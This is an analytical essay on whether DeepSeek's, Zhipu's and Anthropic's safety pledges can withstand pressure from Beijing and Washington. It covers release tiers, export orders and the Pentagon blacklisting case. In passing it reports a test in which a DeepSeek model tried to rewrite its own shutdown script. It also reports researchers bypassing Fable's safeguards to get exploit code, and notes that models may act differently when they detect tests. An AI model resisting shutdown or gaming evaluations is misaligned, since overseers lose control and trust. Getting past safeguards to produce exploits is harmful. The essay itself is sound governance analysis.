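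DeepSeek offers its models as an online service and as downloadable weights, and the policy requires separate approval for each. Before publishing weights, the company will test the model in all four areas without the safeguards that run on its servers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company rates each area separately, so an otherwise average model with one very strong dangerous ability would still be placed in a high tier.

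| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
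| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a written analysis showing a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

Under its policy, DeepSeek will not release a model if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise on deployment, though the published tiers don't commit the company to stop developing such a model. Accounts of the policy also describe no rule about giving a private copy to a customer such as a security agency.

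The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a competitor's release can reduce the analysis that DeepSeek's policy requires. Suppose, with invented scores for cyber ability, that DeepSeek's red line is 70, the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the full analysis. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's next model could score 74, above its own red line, and still be L1, where the policy doesn't require an analysis against the red lines.

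DeepSeek could reply that a slightly weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is free to download. That is a fair argument about a single release, and it is why companies outside China have also thought about risk in relative terms. It works badly if every developer adopts it, because each release then loosens the standard for the rest. GLM-5.3 has already had this effect. If it is still the strongest open model for cyber work, a DeepSeek model just below it could go out under the ordinary procedure. (DeepSeek would still test it without safeguards, so somebody inside the company would know what it could do.)

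The policy may be stricter than it looks because it compares DeepSeek's model with competitors' closed models. DeepSeek can usually test those only through online services that refuse many dangerous requests, so they would tend to look weaker in the risk areas than they are, and DeepSeek's own model would reach L3 sooner. This depends on how DeepSeek makes the comparison, since it might use published test results instead.

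### Who could check the safety margin

The safety of an L3 model depends on whether there is a real margin between it and the red lines. DeepSeek says, in a statement quoted by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The company has not published numbers that would let an outsider measure a model's distance from them.

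DeepSeek's new ethics committee will approve L2 and L3 releases. It must have at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Several of them will have worked on the model or will be responsible for selling it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek has also promised to keep the people who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who release them. This helps, but both groups still answer to the founder, Liang Wenfeng.

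DeepSeek keeps its record of the margin internal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that future releases will come with a statement of which risks the company assessed and why it decided to publish, but that DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis for top-tier models. The article is unsigned and wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing instead of Hangzhou, which is reason for caution, but on this point it agrees with Yicai Global, which describes the records as internal.

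Chinese regulators could ask to see the analysis and would probably get it. The European Commission could ask too, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents about general-purpose models on the European market and evaluate the models itself. But DeepSeek might answer that China's secrecy laws prevent it from handing over an account of how its model attacks computer networks, and it might be right. Only DeepSeek's insiders and Chinese officials are therefore sure to be able to check the margin before a release, and those officials could include someone who wanted a dangerous model published.

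Once the weights are released, anyone can test them against the company's statement, but if the tests show that the margin never existed, it is too late.

### Whether Beijing, customers or EU law prompted these steps

A company may adopt a safety policy because it is worried about its models, or because it wants to satisfy its government, its customers or a foreign regulator. The motive affects the policy's credibility because it indicates what would have to change for the company to drop the policy.

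Europe is a plausible influence on DeepSeek's policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four are almost the same. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* quotes DeepSeek's phrases about "general-purpose" models, "systemic risk" and "high-impact" capabilities, and the AI Act defines systemic risk in nearly the same words. The code also asks for a safety margin, and it asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks where that would help reduce risk. DeepSeek's document is titled a policy summary.

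European law would constrain the company in practice. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and its open-source exemptions don't cover such a model. The largest Chinese model released by October used about twice that amount, so at least one Chinese developer exceeds the threshold, though it may not be DeepSeek. The Act gave the Commission power to fine providers from August 2026. The Future of Life Institute observed that Western companies were updating their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

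However, DeepSeek's four areas could just as easily have come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report by the laboratory, uses a framework it wrote with Concordia AI to assess models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. Grouping the last four as loss of control produces DeepSeek's exact list. Like the Shanghai list, and unlike the European one, DeepSeek's includes chemical and biological risks but not radiological and nuclear ones. The Shanghai framework also uses the term "red lines" for intolerable thresholds, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek took its red-line categories from a later edition of the framework.

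DeepSeek's risk tiers are the part of its policy that least fits the European code. As METR quotes it, the code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, whereas a DeepSeek tier can change overnight because a competitor published something. The policy also centres on whether to publish weights, a question DeepSeek faces anyway because open release is central to its business. DeepSeek most likely took its categories from the Chinese framework, and its wording and perhaps its decision to publish a summary from Europe. A lawyer preparing for questions from the EU could have produced much the same wording without changing any decision about a model.

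If European law does matter to DeepSeek, breaking its pledge could bring a loss that Beijing doesn't control. In the inequality R > G + P, the prospect of European fines raises R, the loss from breaking the pledge, as long as the company earns enough in Europe to care about them. A fine would still have to outweigh P, the penalty that Beijing could impose at home.

Beijing is the more obvious influence. The new attention to loss of control in DeepSeek's policy follows the government's Framework 3.0, released less than three months earlier. The framework is guidance, but OhmyNews reports that the internet regulator uses its risk categories in security assessments and refers to it when companies register their services, so companies benefit from following it. The policy's top tier, for models at the "global frontier", resembles the "global leading level" in the proposed export controls. A model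 that reached L3 would probably also need the commerce ministry's permission to be exported. If DeepSeek then withheld it, outsiders could not tell whether the company or the ministry had made the decision.

Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent had also recently released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Several companies changing course within a few months suggests a common cause. The draft export catalogue is a good candidate because it would prohibit exporting AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure. It would explain the caution about hacking better than the caution about pathogens or manipulation, which the prohibition does not cover. The summer's incidents with American agents are another possible cause, and they could have worried engineers everywhere without any prompting from officials.

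Beijing has not pushed for caution about every open release. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that the government could have stopped companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and concludes that officials did not regard their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. This suggests the state accepted releases that a stricter company might have delayed. The parts of DeepSeek's policy on biology and manipulation seem to go beyond what the state has asked for, which is some evidence that they reflect the company's own views.

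Zhipu announced in September that it would let business customers choose to have none of their data retained, which China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) described as one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. This would appeal to customers worried about the National Intelligence Law, since a company can't hand over records it hasn't kept. It shows that Zhipu will adopt restrictive practices when customers pay for them, but few customers pay for tests of whether a model would help someone make nerve gas.

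Liu Xiaojie (2026) ended a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, by writing that it remains to be seen whether developers will keep safety promises they wrote for themselves once safety conflicts with commercial interest. The same doubt would apply to a company in any country. DeepSeek's policy was at most two days old when the first commentators judged it.

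### What published weights let outsiders test

DeepSeek and Zhipu release their model weights, which makes independent testing much easier than it is with most American developers. When outsiders test downloaded weights, the developer can't see the questions or quietly replace the model partway through, and if two testers disagree, a third can run the same file. Testers don't have to trust the developer or its government, and a ministry can't order changes to a copy already stored outside China.

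It also lets testers separate the model from the filters around it. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model about a week before the December policy, and that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testers limited to the online service would have seen only the lower figure. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so the finding also shows that critical testing of a well-known Chinese model can be done and made public inside China.

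Outside tests have limits even when testers have the model's weights. Testers find the dangers they look for, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a risk that Framework 3.0 also lists. A hidden function that responds only to a secret phrase would be very hard to find. Testing the weights also can't show whether the company's own service runs the same model, so a tester can't rule out that the hosted version was altered at an official's request.

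More importantly for the pledges, outsiders can't learn anything about a company's unpublished models from the weights it publishes. Suppose a developer finishes ten models in a year and publishes eight, and outsiders find all eight acceptable. The other two might be failed experiments, or the company might have withheld them because they crossed a threshold, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. It might also have given one to a state agency and used the other to speed up its own research. The eight good results are equally likely in every case, so they can't show whether the company kept its most important promise, which concerns the two models outsiders can't examine.

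If DeepSeek keeps its policy, its models with the most dangerous abilities will be the hardest to check independently. Outsiders now know its strongest models best because it publishes them, but under the policy it will offer an L3 model that fails to show a sufficient margin only as a service or not at all. That is probably the right choice, since an untested model behind a filter does less damage than a tested one that anybody can alter. But outsiders will have to take a stricter Chinese company more on trust, unless it lets outside evaluators examine a model before deciding whether to release it.

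Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed anything similar, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A foreign government that already doubts a company's independence from the state would learn little from a state assessor's assurance, even if the assessor had examined an unreleased model very thoroughly.

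## How far US companies' pledges depend on Washington

If Washington can overrule American AI companies, foreign governments have the same reason to doubt those companies' safety promises as they have to doubt Zhipu's. In 2026 the American government twice tried to change what Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, did with its products. Anthropic obeyed one demand within hours. It refused the other and sued when the government punished it. Largely because of the lawsuits, outsiders know much more about these two disputes than about any dispute between Beijing and a Chinese developer.

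### What American law lets the government demand

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and makes service providers help them. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a provider a classified directive, and the agencies then tell it whose communications they want. A court that sits in secret reviews the programme's rules every year but doesn't approve individual targets. A company that stores its chatbot's conversations with users in Europe or China would very probably count as a provider, especially since Congress widened the definition in 2024.

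A provider can ask the same court to set a directive aside, and can appeal if it loses. In 2007 Yahoo, which had earlier handed over Shi Tao's data in China, challenged directives issued under a forerunner of Section 702. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008, and the public didn't learn until 2013 that it was the company in the case.

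The FBI can use a national security letter to demand subscriber details and billing records from a communications company without a judge's approval, but it can't get the contents of messages this way. The letter usually comes with a gag order that forbids the company to disclose it. The company can ask a court to set aside the demand, and since 2015 it has also been able to make the government justify the gag order to a judge.

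Neither of these powers is much use to an agency that wants a model, because both concern information about a company's users. Under China's Intelligence Law, by contrast, approved officers may examine or take files of any kind. A closer US equivalent is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts for the national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War with factories and materials in mind, and no court has settled whether it could force an AI developer to remove the restrictions on a model or to train a version without them.

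Export-control law, by contrast, can stop a company from supplying something. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies, so a company that sues has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

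| Power | What the government can demand | Secrecy | Where a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Help with collecting foreigners' communications | Classified | A secret court, with a right of appeal |
| National security letter | Subscriber details and billing records | Usually a gag order | An ordinary federal court |
| Defense Production Act order | Priority for defence contracts | Not normally secret | An ordinary federal court; untested for AI models |
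| Export-control letter | A licence before foreigners receive a product | Sent in private, but the company can publicise it | An ordinary federal court, on narrow grounds |

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

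Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

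Anthropic announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it was complying but disagreed. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but that this action did not follow such a process.

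*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a different one from David Sacks, a former White House official responsible for AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions such a request.

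By the end of the month the two sides agreed on some of the facts. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic was testing its own defence, but it named the models, so others could repeat the work.

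The legal basis for the order looked weak to many lawyers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observed that Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela but applied it to every foreign national. Fable's users never see the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that its answers count as exports. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown cited three advisory opinions in which the department had treated remote access to software as outside its control. The firm did think that a fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis, given the models' reported capabilities. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, although the department had used it without any standards.

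Washington restricted foreign access more than Beijing has proposed to. China's draft export catalogue would let foreigners keep using a restricted model through an app or online service, the kind of access Lutnick's letter cut off.

Bloomberg made the order public on 16 June by publishing the letter. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic does not seem to have sued over it.

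Washington then eased the order in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 26 June that there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Fable became available again worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still discussing with officials which other domestic and foreign partners could use it.

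In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official tests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the controls were lifted after the company agreed to such steps. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as work to ensure "alignment" with American interests. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

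The order is a good example of how a government can obtain safety pledges, though it did not make Anthropic break one, since Washington wanted the model used less. Anthropic described its June promises as partly a continuation of earlier work, which is probably true, but it made them while officials were deciding whether it could sell its newest model. Critics would hardly accept a promise that Zhipu had made to Beijing under those conditions as the company's free choice, so they should discount Anthropic's promises as well.

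Washington also influenced releases through informal requests. On the day Lutnick eased the order, another American developer announced that it was releasing its newest models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. The company had shared the partners' names with officials and called the limited release a short-term step. Chinese developers similarly held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules, but unlike them, the American company said publicly who had asked.

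### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to be less restrictive. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests mostly on undisputed facts.

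Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

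On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

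Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Early in March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two separate laws. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, and Anthropic's executives said it could cost billions of dollars, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

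Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What it could affect | Pentagon contracts for military information systems | Civilian agencies as well, after a review |
| First decision | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court declines to suspend it |
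| Main decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; the government opposed it on 18 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspected retaliation from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her writing in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude. By August the government had given her its reasons in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had given up their main argument, that Anthropic kept hidden access to its models after delivery. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Their remaining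 argument was that Anthropic had lost the government's "trust" by criticising it in the press.

Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing, and exceeded its authority under the supply chain law. She noted that Pentagon officials kept negotiating a contract with the company, an alleged saboteur, after the ban. MeriTalk stressed that her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

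The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean something like "control", so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

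Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. The government replied that the case raises no broad legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems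 and out of contractors' work for it.

This is the closest thing on record, in either country, to a conflict case. A company had set limits, its government wanted them removed, and the company kept them despite serious consequences. The limits were not Seoul-style safety thresholds, although Amodei defended them partly on grounds of reliability. They also existed only as contract terms. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it could not tell whether the limits held in practice. Hegseth also told Amodei that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so a company can keep its own promise and the government can still get the capability elsewhere.

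### How much a court is worth

Courts change the sums for a company deciding whether to defy its government. The earlier inequality, R > G + P, weighed the loss from breaking a pledge against the gain from selling the model plus the penalty for refusing the government. Suppose a court would cancel the penalty with probability q, and a lawsuit costs L. The company now keeps its pledge if

R > G + (1 − q)P + L

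With invented values of R = 5, G = 1, P = 6 and L = 0.5, a company that cannot go to court faces a total of 7, which is more than R, so it gives in. If it can go to court and has an even chance of winning (q = 0.5), the total falls to 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5, and it holds out. It would hold out at any q above about 0.42.

In China, q is probably close to zero for a demand from the security services. In the United States, q is clearly above zero, since Anthropic won one of its two cases, but the September ruling lowered it for any company that the Pentagon blacklists under the same law. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic's argument serves its own interest, but it is right about the incentive.

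The formula slightly overstates how much the courts protect companies, because a company may suffer much of the penalty before it wins. Lin suspended the California designation four weeks after Trump's announcement, and customers could look for other suppliers in the meantime. The June order lasted 18 days, probably too short for a lawsuit to have made much difference.

### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

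American companies' safety pledges, like Chinese ones, don't come from the companies alone. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and others joined later. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information on risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased weights, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and help solve society's greatest challenges. The commitments set no thresholds and include no promise to halt development.

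Much of the Seoul text comes from the White House document. The Seoul promises to report what a model can do and to help with great challenges repeat much of its wording, and the AIIA Commitments echo them. The Chinese signatories have therefore endorsed phrases that go back to a US government document, so it is hard to infer much about any company's wishes from the words it signed.

The second pledge came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It deals more with who checks each company than with what the company tests, and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding.

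Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the appeals court and seven months after Trump had told every agency to stop using its products. It may well have believed in outside auditors, but it had strong reason to appear beside the president even if it did not. The same is true of the companies that signed the AIIA Commitments at the invitation of an arm of their regulator. The two countries look more alike in who drew up the pledges than critics of the Chinese texts acknowledge. The clearest exceptions are the three Chinese signatures on the Seoul Commitments.

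American policy has shifted as abruptly as China's. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap an export rule that covered model weights, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. Ten days later Lutnick sent his letter. If a pledge is reliable because Washington backs it, it could lose that backing within a single presidency.

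### Anthropic's pause promise

Competition can lead a company to drop a safety pledge without government involvement. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

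Hegseth coincidentally delivered his ultimatum on the same day. The Pentagon wanted different terms of use, and nothing in the court's account connects those demands with the pause pledge. Competition is a much better explanation. The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful rivals get ahead, which may be true. But if every developer adopted this rule, at most one would ever have to pause, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead. The company in second place would carry on, and as the leader's lead shrank, it would have a reason to carry on too.

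DeepSeek's release policy is similar, because its tiers depend on what competitors have already published. Developers in both countries have thus made their caution depend on one another's conduct, and neither government seems to have asked them to. Anthropic's change is also in tension with its Seoul promise, which contains no exception for companies that are behind. However, the Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, so Anthropic may still have complied with its wording.

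The episode is evidence that independence from the state does not make a pledge dependable. In February 2026 the company kept two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed, but dropped a more important promise that no official had asked it to drop.

### American companies as seen from China

Chinese officials and researchers often regard American AI companies as instruments of American power. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, expressed this view in a September 2026 article. The military researchers saw Google DeepMind the same way, and similar fears were reportedly behind that summer's talks on overseas access to Chinese models. Chen runs the ministry that would make most use of the Intelligence Law, so he has an interest in concluding that the US also uses its companies this way.

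Some good evidence supports the Chinese view. Anthropic, probably the American developer most willing to quarrel with its government, allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. In August, while Anthropic was suing the government, it was also discussing with officials the use of Mythos in sensitive work. When Washington relaxed the June order, American organisations got the most capable model first. Hegseth also said that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon, which sounds much like Chinese officials' view of how companies should behave.

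Most of this evidence shows only association. Like the American evidence about Zhipu and the PLA, it reveals little about what a company would do under orders. The February dispute is much better evidence about compulsion because it shows how a company declined to serve American power in two specific ways and how the government reacted. Chinese readers can reasonably consider the reaction more important than the refusal.

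### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

The US and Chinese governments have each shown that they can stop a company from supplying something. Lutnick took two models offline worldwide with one letter, and Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus. Forcing a company to supply something is harder. China's Intelligence Law is the clearer legal tool for this, since the US Defense Production Act has never been tested on an AI model.

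Outsiders could also see more of Anthropic's dispute than of Manus's. Anthropic named its government and described the order on the evening it arrived, whereas Manus did not name the government it was obeying. This difference nearly disappears for surveillance, because Section 702 directives are classified. The Yahoo case suggests that a company can fight one in court for years without the public knowing its name. The lack of public cases of American agencies using these powers on AI companies is therefore as weak a reassurance as the lack of public cases under the Chinese law.

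People who see a difference in kind between the two countries argue that American companies can refuse their government. Anthropic sued its own government in two courts, published its reasons, kept selling its products to everyone else and won one of the cases. A federal judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Legislators from the president's own party signed hostile questions about the June order. A Chinese developer has no comparable court, press or legislature to turn to. On this view, the main difference is that the American government does not decide the outcome of its own disputes, however often it wins them.

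The argument that US and Chinese companies differ only in degree starts with how Anthropic responded to a government order. Anthropic thought the June letter was unjustified, and several lawyers thought it exceeded the law, but the company complied within an evening and later offered concessions. The Commerce Department stretched a rule about foreign military intelligence to cover a Canadian employee of an American customer, much as an officer in Beijing could stretch the undefined word "intelligence". War on the Rocks published an essay criticizing the order for bypassing the usual division of work between Congress, agencies and courts. Just Security warned that private directives of this kind leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Chinese companies can also resist their government by lobbying and stalling, and they sometimes get rules softened.

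The difference between the two countries seems to be one of degree when a government demands that a company stop supplying a model, because both governments can do this quickly and a court would usually rule too late to matter. It looks more like a difference of kind when the demand is to hand over a model or remove its limits, because an American company has a real chance of refusing in public and surviving. This second kind of demand threatens a promise to hold back a dangerous model, so an American company's promise deserves more credit here than a Chinese company's. How much more depends on a few judges in Washington and on the government's power to compel companies under the Defense Production Act, which nobody has yet used in this way. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, but blacklisted the company instead.
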